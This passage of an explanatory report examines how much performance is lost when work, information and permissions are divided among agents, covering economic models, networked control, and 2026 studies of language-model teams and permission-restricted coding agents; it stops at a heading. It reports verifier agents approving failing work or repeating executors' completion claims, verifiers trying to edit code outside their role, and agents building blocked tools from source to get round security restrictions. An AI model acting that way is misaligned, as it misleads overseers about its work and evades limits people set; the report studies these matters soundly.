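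The formulas of Alonso and colleagues give the following losses, as percentages above the lowest loss possible with full information.

| Weight on own division | Importance of coordination (w) | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 16.2% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 14.4% | 17.3% |

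Centralisation does better only when coordination matters and managers are strongly biased towards their own divisions. If the weight on a manager's own division is above 0.5 but below 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralisation does better however great the need for coordination, w. If w is small enough, decentralisation does better at any weight above 0.5. A great need for coordination is therefore not enough to justify centralising, but decentralising may gain almost nothing in such cases either. With a weight of 0.6 and a w of 10, its advantage is less than 0.02 percentage points.

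The result depends on the divisions being alike and deciding at the same time. If one division moves first, or depends more on coordination than the other, centralisation performs better whenever coordination matters enough, although decentralisation still performs better if the managers' bias is small enough. Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of their predictions, but they describe firms whose practices fit. General Motors set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, and it tied managers' bonuses to the profit of the whole company. In the early 1990s, BP's exploration business split into almost 50 units and combined peer groups with rewards for helping other units.

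In the model, headquarters has all the permissions and the whole goal, but it learns about local conditions only from the managers. A coordinator that can read the order book and the supplier's offers itself doesn't have this problem, and would be the broad agent, with no loss. The comparison applies to coordinators that rely on reports from agents with their own targets.

### Influence that fades with distance

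In a large network, an agent may need to know a lot about its neighbours and almost nothing about agents far away. An example is a long line of agents with the quadratic payoff, where each agent's action is coupled only to its two neighbours' actions. The conditions are again independent with mean 0. The table shows the percentage of the full-information payoff that the team loses when each agent sees the conditions up to a given number of links away.

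| Links visible in each direction | Loss when q = 0.4 | Loss when q = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 12% | 62% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 23% |

An agent's best action depends on its neighbour's action, which depends on the next neighbour's condition, and so on down the line. When q is 0.4, each extra link halves the weight on a condition, so the loss falls to about a quarter. When q is 0.49, each link reduces the weight by only 18%. At 0.5, the payoff is no longer strictly concave and the weight stops falling with each link.

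*Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* (2022) proves a similar result for systems that change over time, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Once each controller has information from beyond some minimum distance, the performance loss compared with the best central controller shrinks exponentially with each additional link. Extending that distance requires more communication and computation, so the designer has to balance these against the performance loss. *Distributed Policy Gradient for Linear Quadratic Networked Control with Limited Communication Range* (2024) describes a related finding that if direct links between parts of such a system weaken exponentially with distance, the best central rule puts roughly exponentially less weight on distant parts.

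Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) proved in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* that, even in nonlinear systems, influence fades with distance if agents directly affect only their neighbours and discount future rewards. Their examples include traffic signals, where the queue on one road depends on the queues and signals at adjacent roads. An event k + 1 links away cannot affect an agent's reward for k + 1 steps. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the event can change the agent's expected total reward by at most a fraction γ^(k+1) of the maximum possible.

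How far an agent has to see therefore depends on γ, the weight it gives to future rewards. To bring this limit below 1%, it must see 6 links if γ is 0.5, 43 if γ is 0.9 and 458 if γ is 0.99. The limit is much tighter in systems where the effect of the starting state fades quickly. If that effect on each agent at least halves with every step, the distance for a γ of 0.9 can fall from 43 links to about 4.

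This limits the error in an agent's estimate of its future reward, which differs from the loss from a narrow mandate. Qu and colleagues use it to train agents that consult nearby agents while learning and afterwards act only on what they see themselves. Their method gets close to a point where small changes to the agents' rules no longer help, but a much better joint plan may exist. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does bound the gap to the best central policy in problems where influence fades polynomially, which can be much slower than exponentially. Influence that falls with the square of distance is 4 times smaller at 20 links than at 10, while influence that halves at every link is about 1,000 times smaller.

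Several common features of delegated work weaken these results. Agents that maximise a long-run average do not discount the future, so the general argument fails, although *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that influence still fades in a large class of such problems. If every agent edits the same file or serves the same customer, they are all within a link or two of each other. A neighbourhood can also include many agents. Within three links, an agent on a line can reach 6 others, while an agent in a network without loops where every agent has four neighbours can reach 52.

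### Why redundancy makes division harder

The maintenance study by Bhustali and colleagues varied how many of its four components a system needs and measured the effect on the loss. Four agents each look after one component, which can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step, an agent can do nothing, repair its component, or inspect it and get an imperfect reading. Repairs cost between 30 and 90. The agents share the total cost, which includes a large penalty if the system fails. In the series version, the system needs all four components. In the others it needs three, two or only one, and the last of these is the parallel version mentioned earlier.

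The study compared seven decentralised learning algorithms with a near-optimal central plan. It also tested two algorithms that train a single central agent, and a fixed inspection and repair routine with carefully tuned settings. The table uses the best of ten training runs for each algorithm.

| Components needed | Cost of near-optimal plan | Decentralised, average extra cost | Better central learner, extra cost | Fixed routine, extra cost |
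|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (series) | 747.5 | 2.0 (0.3%) | 0.3% | 22% |
| 3 | 303.9 | 6.6 (2.2%) | 2.6% | 18% |
| 2 | 138.6 | 7.8 (5.6%) | 2.2% | 15% |
| 1 (parallel) | 50.4 | 5.2 (10.3%) | 0.8% | 39% |

The percentage loss rises steadily with redundancy, partly because a redundant system costs much less to maintain. The absolute extra cost peaks when the system needs two components, but it is still more than twice as high in the parallel system as in the series system, so the lower total cost explains only part of the trend. The trend also held in systems with two or three components and with half the failure penalty.

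In a simplified case with two components, dividing repairs between two agents raises the average cost only when one component is redundant. Repairing the first component costs 50, repairing the second costs 30, and system failure costs 240. Each component has independently failed with probability one half, and each agent sees only its own. If the system needs both components, each agent should repair its own whenever it has failed. This costs 40 on average, and a broad agent that sees both components could do no better. If the system needs only one component, a broad agent would repair the cheaper one only when both had failed, for an average cost of 7.5. Separate agents can't tell whether the other component still works, so their best plan is for the second agent to repair its component whenever it fails. This costs 15 on average, twice as much as with a broad agent.

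Redundancy also makes the best plan harder to learn. Bhustali and colleagues analysed a game in which both components have failed. With the costs above, the first agent's repair saves 190 in the series system if the other agent also repairs, and wastes 50 if it doesn't. In the parallel system, the repair saves 190 if the other agent does nothing and wastes 50 if it repairs. The average benefit is 70 in both systems, so a method that gives each action a single score, regardless of what the other agent does, recommends repairing both components in either system. Repairing both is right for the series system, but in the parallel system it costs 80 instead of 30. The two algorithms in the study that combine separate scores for each agent had some of the largest losses in the four-component parallel system, 12.5% and 15.4%.

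One of the seven decentralised algorithms gave every agent all the information but had each choose its action separately. Its loss still rose from 0.3% in the series system to 6.8% in the parallel one. Agents with the same full information could each work out the whole optimal plan and do their part of it, so this 6.8% is execution loss. The best algorithm that used only local information lost 6.3%, and the best plan possible under the same limits must do at least as well. If the central baseline is optimal, the restriction loss is therefore at most 6.3%, and the rest of the 10.3% average comes from imperfect learning. The baseline may not be optimal, though, because the solver stopped after 48 hours with a lower bound of 43.7 on the cost, which leaves room for a better plan than the baseline's 50.4.

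In the policy that lost 6.3%, the two agents with the cheapest repairs each repaired their component every five steps, at staggered times, and the other two let their components fail. A fixed schedule like this can partly replace communication, because each agent can rely on what the others will do without seeing their components. Training did not always produce such a solution. For one algorithm, two of the ten runs ended with costs above 220, more than four times the near-optimal cost.

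### Choosing the boundaries by their cost

Engineers often divide a system by its physical layout or by the strength of the links between its parts. Blizard and Stockar (2025), in *Optimality Loss Minimization in Distributed Control with Application to District Heating*, instead compared divisions by how well the resulting controllers performed. In their simulation, a plant sends hot water through pipes to four buildings. The aim is to lose as little heat as possible while keeping each building within 2°C of its target temperature. Each local controller manages a group of the network's 15 elements, which include the plant, pipes and buildings. Each controller optimises its own objective, and the controllers exchange predicted temperatures, pressures and flows until the predictions agree.

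Blizard and Stockar scored each division by adding three terms, where a lower score is better:

score = cost ratio + 0.04 × rounds of messages + 0.06 × elements in the largest group

The cost ratio divides the total cost under local control by the cost under central control. It resembles the price of anarchy, but uses the equilibrium the controllers reach from a standard starting point instead of the worst equilibrium. Without the other two terms, the best choice would be to leave the network undivided. The last term rewards small groups because they are quicker to optimise. At its weight, making the largest group one element smaller offsets up to 6 percentage points of extra cost.

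There are about 1.4 billion ways to divide 15 elements. The search examined 81,186 and ruled out the rest on the assumption that further splits never reduce the cost ratio or the number of rounds. That assumption may be wrong when controllers have local objectives, since tighter limits can then improve an equilibrium, as in Braess's network. The controllers reached agreement within the 20 rounds allowed in only 6.2% of the divisions examined.

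The winning division had three groups, the largest with six elements, and needed two rounds. Its cost ratio was 1.003, for a score of 1.443. Blizard and Stockar then simulated 12 hours of a January day to compare this division with another that split the pipes into groups of similar size, based on how strongly a coefficient related to heat capacity linked them.

| Control | Heat lost (gigajoules) | Total cost | Extra cost |
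|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.85 | 5,620 | |
| Division chosen by performance | 1.88 | 5,660 | 0.7% |
| Division chosen by link strength | 2.26 | 6,790 | 20.8% |

The central controller had the buildings store heat and take turns drawing hot water. The division chosen by performance kept much of this pattern. With the other division, the flows were steadier and more hot water bypassed the buildings, so the water returned hotter and the pipes lost more heat.

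In the better division, the parts of one group were not all physically connected to each other. Blizard and Stockar suggest that this made the group's controller give more weight to its effects on the other two groups. The strength of the physical links was a poor guide to dividing the network because it left out constraints on flow and pressure, and how each controller's objective would affect its behavior. These results come from one small network on one winter day, and the best division may change with the weather and the heat already stored in the buildings.

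## How much do language-model agents lose when information and roles are divided?

Dividing information among agents need not reduce performance if they can exchange messages freely, because they can share everything they know and one of them can then carry out the plan a broad agent would have chosen. The restriction loss is then close to zero. If the agents also share a goal, there is no objective loss, so any remaining loss is execution loss. Three studies from 2026 tested language models under roughly these conditions, although two also limited what the agents could send or do.

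### Two halves of one problem

Sun and colleagues compared a single model with two copies of it working together on 32 puzzles. In the maze puzzle, each agent in a pair got a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed every cell. The agents exchanged messages until one declared the task finished or they reached 50 exchanges. A program scored their answer from 0 to 1. The study covered 11 models and ran each puzzle 50 times per model in each condition. In one extra condition, a single agent received both partial views and had to merge them.

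| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The last column compares two agents with one agent that sees the whole problem. It averages the percentage losses for each model and puzzle, so it differs slightly from the percentage loss calculated from the average scores. Over all the puzzles, the average loss was 28%.

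A single agent lost at most 0.05 when it had to merge the two views, so reasoning was not the main difficulty. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to merge their views through conversation. An agent could have copied its whole view into its first message, so nearly all of the loss is execution loss. Spatial puzzles probably had the largest losses because agents can number rows and columns from different corners, and one wrong step makes the rest of a route wrong.

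The three types of puzzle ranked in the same order for every model, and the loss was steadily smaller for more capable models. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score. One of the strongest, gpt-5, scored 0.994 alone, and two copies of it seem to have averaged 0.932, a loss of 6%. (The paper calls 0.932 a pair's score in one place and a lone agent's in another, but it fits the other figures better as a pair's score.) On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents did better than a lone copy.

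### How the conversations fail

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations, then grouped the descriptions into four kinds of failure:

- An agent states something that neither view contains. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls. Its partner never questioned the list, and the pair planned a route around walls that did not exist.
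- Neither agent asks the other for a missing fact. Two gpt-4o-mini agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 entries right.
- The agents commit to an answer without first setting out what the two views show together. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents ended a maze after four messages, having agreed on a single move.
- The agents accept an answer without checking it. In another maze, an agent proposed a route through a cell that its own combined map marked as a wall, and ended the task in the same message.

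Two thirds of the failed conversations showed at least two of these faults, and 13% showed none. Skipping the combined summary was the best single predictor of the loss. A fault that accompanies failure may not cause it, so the researchers also tried to correct the faults by adding four instructions to the agents' prompt: cite the source of every figure, ask the partner a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have the other agent redo the work before finishing.

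The new prompt recovered 38% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 52%. Without the instruction to redo the work, the other three instructions recovered only 10%. The agents took fewer turns but wrote 43% more text, so extra computation may have contributed. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since it is 0.079 in the main results but 0.037 in an appendix (from 0.402 to 0.439 across 31 puzzles). Pairs of all 11 models averaged about 0.62, so the prompt test may have used weaker models, and stronger ones may have less to gain.

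### Essential facts spread across a team

Puzzles make it easy to split information evenly, but in real documents a few facts usually decide the answer. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built 341 test problems from contracts, court cases, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem they identified a set of essential facts:

1. Start from the correct answer and the reasoning behind it, and mark every passage that the reasoning uses.
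2. Check that a model can justify the answer from those passages alone.
3. Remove one passage at a time. Keep it in the set only if the answer is no longer fully supported without it.

The remaining facts are together sufficient, and each is necessary. In a payroll-tax problem, for example, one necessary fact is a payment of $5,012. Code-repair problems allow many correct solutions, so the researchers could test necessity only loosely for those. Eight human raters, two for each of four fields, examined 20 of the finished sets. Each pair judged all five of its sets sufficient, and in 18 sets both raters considered every fact necessary.

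Park and colleagues gave the same facts either to one model or to a team in which each member held one fact. The team's coordinator questioned one member at a time, received up to 15 replies and made the decision. The team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower, averaged over eight models. The drop ranged from 7 points for code repair to 41 for problems about banking regulations.

Some individual results look more like technical faults than failures to share facts. On merger agreements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 97% alone to 3% as a team, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 73% as a team. Teams that produced no valid final decision counted as failures, so badly formatted output may explain some of these drops.

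Most of the 22.9 points is probably execution loss, since members could report their facts to the coordinator. Limits on message length add some restriction loss. In one test, GPT-5.5 teams working from legal documents succeeded 55% of the time with a 32-token message limit and 79% with a 128-token limit, with no further gain at 256. Short limits could matter more for the code-repair problems, where a single essential item averaged about 3,600 tokens.

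Performance also depended on how the team communicated. On 59 finance problems, two Qwen3 models scored 18 points higher when members took turns than when a coordinator chose whom to question. The gap grew to 31 points when one member held all but one of the essential facts, partly because the coordinator's narrow questions drew out only some of what that member knew. When the question listed the topics of each member's facts, more than half of this increase disappeared. The 22.9-point average comes only from teams with a coordinator, so the same agents might lose less under another arrangement.

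### Facts that agents have to find

In a further condition, team members received source documents containing their essential facts instead of the facts themselves, and success fell by another 19.9 points. This drop is also execution loss, but it doesn't result from dividing the work, because a single agent would also have to find the facts.

Park and colleagues also tested single agents that had all the documents. For GPT-5.5, the two setups can be compared directly on 256 problems from eight of the twelve collections. The single agent solved 137 and the team solved 134. The team did better on company filings, solving 46 of 60 problems against the single agent's 33, perhaps because each member had less to read. The single agent did better on banking regulations (16 of 18 against 10) and on tax (18 of 45 against 10). Qwen3-235B-A22B, an older model, did worse overall as a team, solving 28%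 of the problems in nine of the collections compared with 41% alone.

Giving more agents access to the documents can also lower a team's success rate. In one version of the tax problems, Park and colleagues gave essential facts directly to only some members. When the other members read source documents and reported on them, the team succeeded 21% of the time. Success rose to 69% when the researchers deleted those members' messages and asked for a new decision. The best plan would have been to ignore the messages, so this is execution loss, but the designer could have avoided it by giving those members less information.

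### What agents learned from the team's result

If poor communication causes much of the loss, training should reduce that loss. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward that depended only on the team's final decision. GPT-5.5 scored the decisions.

Training raised the score of four-member teams without a coordinator from 25.5% to an average of 40.8% across three runs, measured on a held-out set of finance problems. Training on that collection had used teams of only two or three. In the run the researchers examined closely, the share of problems in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

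On a separate set of problems, the researchers tested whether the gain came from better conversations or from better decisions based on them. They had the trained and untrained models make new decisions from each other's conversations. The trained team's conversations raised scores by 7 points whichever model decided, and the trained model did not decide significantly better than the untrained one when given the same conversation. On the held-out problems, however, the share of essential facts that came up in conversation did not rise. Teams reached a final decision more often on those problems, which can raise the score even if they share no more information.

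With a coordinator, training raised scores on contract problems from 12% to 22%, and the coordinator learned to question every member. The 22% may be too high because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of the model to keep. On merger agreements, which were not in the training, the coordinator still questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

### Separate planner, executor and verifier

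Many systems assign roles by prompt, so nothing prevents one agent from doing another's job. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces three roles through operating-system permissions. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot open or change the project's files. An executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. A verifier reads the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, then approves or rejects the work, but cannot edit files or run tests.

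Kim and colleagues compared this team with two kinds of single agent. The solo agent has the full requirements and all the permissions, while the restricted agent has the executor's tools but only the brief. The gap between their scores is meant to measure the value of the missing requirements, and the team's score shows how much of that value the planner can pass on.

One software project illustrates how a team can help. It contained three plausible file layouts, and only the requirements stated which was correct. The restricted agent chose the wrong one and scored 0.10. The solo agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the project and scored 0.45. The team scored 1.00 because the planner picked out the crucial instruction and the executor followed it.

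Across 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the team scored 0.5 points more than the solo agent on a 100-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team scored 15.7 points higher in the fifth of tasks where the solo agent did worst and 8.8 higher in the next fifth, but between 6.8 and 10.1 lower in each of the top three fifths. Kim and colleagues suggest that planning helps when a single agent is stuck, while the verifier can spoil work that is already nearly right. In a repair to the Django web framework, for example, the verifier requested an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a working test while adding it.

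Some of this pattern could be chance. If two identical agents each score 0 or 1 on every task with equal probability, and we sort the tasks by the first agent's scores, the second will appear to gain half a point on average where the first scored 0 and lose half a point where it scored 1. Kim and colleagues sorted tasks by the same solo scores that they compared with the team's, so luck would produce gains on tasks with low solo scores and losses on tasks with high ones, even if teams made no difference. They used settings that reduce randomness, but in another test 29% of outcomes changed between versions of the same task. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of solo runs would remove the problem.

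### What reached the executor, and what the verifier let through

Information could get lost when the planner wrote to the executor and when the executor acted on those messages. On 15 tasks, Kim and colleagues searched the agents' messages and commands for key terms from the requirements. The planner's messages contained 79% of the terms on average. Of the terms the planner passed on, an average of 21% (median 13%) appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The true share of information that got through is higher, since an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words. The planner was free to send the requirements in full, so any information lost here counts as execution loss.

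Removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points, while adding the planner to a team without one raised it by 2.4. In a separate test that mixed three models across the roles, verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests and rejected only 6.6% of those that passed. The approval rate for failing work was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures exclude the nearly half of runs that ended without a verdict. If each missing verdict counts as a rejection, verifiers approved 22.3% of the failing work.

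These approvals involve both kinds of loss. A verifier that cannot run tests will miss some faults however carefully it reads, which is restriction loss. Many verifiers also approved work without looking at the evidence, or repeated the executor's statement that the work was complete, which is execution loss. In a small trial with people in the same three roles, the human verifiers approved all 11 submissions. None of these passed every automatic check, although the regrading may have missed some valid work. The study does not show how much better the verifiers would have done with permission to run tests.

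Enforcing the roles with system permissions instead of prompts did not significantly change the share of tasks that teams completed (40.5% compared with 42.7%), but it reduced the number of times verifiers tried to edit the code from 256 to 72.

### Why newer models may lose more or less

A better model can reduce execution loss but not restriction loss. The newest models tested were gpt-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the puzzles, GPT-5.5 in TeamGym, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in TeamBench. All are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the measured losses may not hold for those models.

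GPT-5.5 lost less from dividing the facts than the average TeamGym model. With all its problems pooled, it succeeded about 94% of the time alone and 82% as a team, a loss of 12 points compared with the average model's 22.9. Most of the loss came from three collections: reviews of medical records, questions about codebases, and code repair. Its success rate fell from 87% to 48% on these, but only from 96% to 91% on the other nine.

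A loss can also go unseen until models are good enough to solve the task alone. GPT-5.5 solved 72% of the code-repair problems alone and 19% as a team. The other seven models solved none either way, so working as a team could not lower their scores. As single agents improve, the gap will widen unless teams improve just as quickly. Sun and colleagues found that losses shrink as models become more capable, but their finding applies to puzzles that most single models could already solve.

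### Unequal comparisons

Teams usually use more computation than a single agent. In the puzzle study, the single agent produced an answer and reviewed it once, while pairs could exchange dozens of messages. A single agent with as much computation as the pair might have scored higher still, so the loss from dividing the problem could be larger than 28%. In TeamBench, extra computation could explain some of the team's gains on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues tested two solo agents that planned more explicitly before acting. On 28 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, these scored 0.64 and 0.70, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary solo agent and 0.75 for the team. More explicit planning therefore did not help, but a solo agent given as much total computation as the team might still improve.

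The tests also deliberately separate information that belongs together. In the puzzles, neither half of the information is enough to find the answer. Park and colleagues checked that no team member could solve a problem from its own material, and for their main results they gave each essential fact to a different member. An organisation dividing real work would try to keep closely linked facts with one agent, so it should lose less performance. TeamBench is more varied, with 161 of its 851 task templates written so that crucial requirements appear only in the planner's documents. Most of the others come from public bug reports.

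Park and colleagues also kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts. This ensures that the problems are solvable, but it favours the single agent. The set includes problems that GPT-5.5 solved once by luck and excludes those that it happened to miss but a team might have solved. Some of GPT-5.5's 12-point loss may come from this selection.

The single-agent baseline is least reliable in TeamBench. On 90 tasks, several models did better without the full requirements than with them.

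| Model | Solo | Restricted | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8% | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

Since restriction loss cannot be negative, the low solo scores of the last four models must reflect poor execution or chance, and these scores make the teams look better than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6's team scores 20 points higher than its solo agent, but about the same as a single agent with only the brief. With GPT-5.4, the single agent with the brief beats the team by 8 points. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest solo score, and its three results are within 5 points of each other, which could easily be chance with 90 tasks.

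## What do fewer permissions and shorter planning horizons cost?

TeamBench used permissions to keep three agents in separate roles, but an agent working alone can also have a narrow mandate. It may lack permission for an action its task calls for, or its training may reward only results that arrive soon.

### Granting too much and withholding too much

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents usually depart from it by starting with broad access to files, credentials and the network.

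Withholding a permission that an agent needs can make its task fail. Granting one it doesn't need rarely hurts performance, but it increases the harm the agent could do if someone hijacked it. The same set of permissions can contain both errors. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models had to work out which permissions a task needed. The models left out necessary permissions and included unused or sensitive ones, so making the models more generous or more cautious overall would have reduced one error and increased the other.

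A task may also have more than one minimal set of sufficient permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its cloud services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so someone still has to choose between them.

The average cost of removing a permission is the chance that a task requires it times the value lost without it. Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent can change suppliers' bank details and cancel orders. It never needs to change bank details, so removing that permission costs nothing. It needs to cancel a mistaken order in one week out of 50, and each mistaken order that goes through costs 5,000 dollars, so removing the permission to cancel costs an average of 100 dollars a week. If the agent can instead ask a person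 to cancel the order, at a cost of 50 dollars in staff time, the average falls to 1 dollar a week.

Activity logs are a poor way to tell these two permissions apart. If the need to cancel has about a 2% chance of arising each week, independently of other weeks, there is a 35% chance that a full year's log will show no cancellations. *Aletheia* (2026) tests permissions more directly by removing one and checking whether the agent can still complete a coding task. But a permission that the agent doesn't need for one task may be essential for another.

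### Coding agents under security restrictions

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what common security restrictions cost. They tested 12 models, each with its own agent software, on 89 command-line tasks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. Each attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

- Under the open policy, agents had administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and a writable file system.
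- Under the intermediate policy, they lost only the administrator rights.
- Under the strictest policy, they could also reach only approved internet domains and write only to a few folders.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which appeared as ordinary error messages. Under the strictest policy, every model solved fewer tasks and cost more per task. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate (7.1 percentage points) but the largest rise in cost per task (167%). Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate (18.3 points), and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost per task (16%).

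Davidovich and colleagues then checked whether each task was still possible. Seven were impossible because the policy prohibited something the task required. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's published solution still worked. For the other 32, the researchers had to write new solutions that complied with the policy.

| Tasks still possible | Success, open policy | Success, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
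| Published solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| A new solution is necessary (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% |

The 2-point drop in the top row is too small to distinguish from chance. These agents' performance barely fell when they could do without the missing permissions, but it fell a lot when they had to find another way to do the task.

Failures on the seven impossible tasks are restriction loss. On the other 82, a solution existed within the limits, so the drop in success is execution loss. (If the value of a task also accounts for the resources used to complete it, a longer permitted route adds some restriction loss.) On those 82 tasks, the drop ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. A better agent could recover most of what Claude Sonnet 5 lost without any change in the policy.

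Losing administrator rights accounted for most of the drop in success. Average success on the 82 tasks fell from 72.5% to 66.9% under the intermediate policy, and slightly further, to 65.1%, under the strictest. Testing the other restrictions separately might have shown a larger effect, since some tasks had already failed for lack of administrator rights.

The agents seldom gave up. About 59% of the additional failures were runs that used up the time limit, and 37% were wrong solutions. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times under both the open and the strictest policy on each of two tasks. On a task that involved building a compiler, success stayed at 84% but the median cost rose 2.9 times. On a task that used a machine-learning library, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building blocked tools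 from source code. A longer time limit might therefore recover some of the lost success, at extra cost.

Tests of individual security systems from 2025 gave mixed results. According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL lowered task success by several points and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, while Progent largely preserved performance. Each test covered only one configuration, so neither shows how performance changes as the rules tighten.

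### Permissions by role, by task or on request

Organisations often give an agent a fixed set of permissions that covers everything its role might require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* compares this with choosing permissions for each task. It uses 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Its measure of exposure weights the most dangerous permissions three times as heavily as the least dangerous. Compared with granting all 15, role limits removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted the permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

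However, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but granted something unnecessary in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at a similar setting. Before the experiment, the researcher decided that a system fit for practical use should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met this standard. Small error rates add up when a task needs several permissions. If a system has an independent 5% chance of wrongly withholding each necessary permission, 23% of tasks that need five will lack at least one.

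The study compared predictions with labels and did not run any agents. Some tasks with a missing permission might still succeed through a workaround, as many did in the command-line tests. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it counts the removal of necessary permissions as reduced exposure.

Wrongly withholding a permission does less harm if the agent can ask for it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system in which an action outside the task's scope opens a dialog with the user instead of failing. Permissions can also expire during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes a timeout setting and needs access to a second file for only one step. A fixed list of permissions would leave that file open for the whole run, whereas the proposed system grants access for the step and then withdraws it. Withdrawing access doesn't reduce performance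 unless the agent needs the file again later.

Frequent permission requests take up people's time and may stop them from checking carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

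Parkinson and colleagues also describe an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools in every repository the user can access. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but it would not let the agent fix a failing build if that were its next task. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent a small permanent set of permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum the owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. The price is higher for more powerful permissions and for dangerous combinations, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out. The agent sees these prices while planning, so it can choose a method that needs less access. Unlike the shadow prices discussed earlier, these prices would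 be set by administrators' judgement, and a price set too high would in effect deny the permission. The proposal includes no measurements of how well agents would respond to the prices.

Training can also teach an agent to leave unnecessary permissions unused. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks, rewarding success and penalising access beyond what each task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess access rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The overall success rate, regardless of access, rose from about 69% to 99.3%, so most of the gain came from learning to do the tasks. These figures come from the best of three training runs, which scored 97.6% on a smaller test where the other two scored about 86%.

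### Rewards that stop at the next step

A short planning horizon can lower performance even if the agent has every permission it needs. Suppose an agent runs a machine for four days. On the first day it can do ordinary work, which earns 10, or install a new tool, which costs 5. The tool raises earnings from 10 to 20 on each of the other three days. Over the four days, installing the tool earns −5 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 55, while doing only ordinary work earns 40.

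If the agent's reward covers only the current day, it declines the tool, because −5 is 15 less than 10. An agent that counts two days also declines, because 15 is less than 20. One that counts three days installs the tool, because 35 is more than 30. The horizon has to be long enough for the tool's later gains to exceed its initial loss, and extending it further doesn't change the decision here.

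This is objective loss, since the agent knows about the tool and is allowed to install it but has no reason to. A designer can therefore remove the loss by changing the reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that for rewards on individual steps to be harmless, the behaviour that earns the most total step reward must also lead to the best final outcome. A reward based only on the latest observation can violate this condition by ignoring earlier evidence.

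### Replacing later rewards with an overseer's judgement

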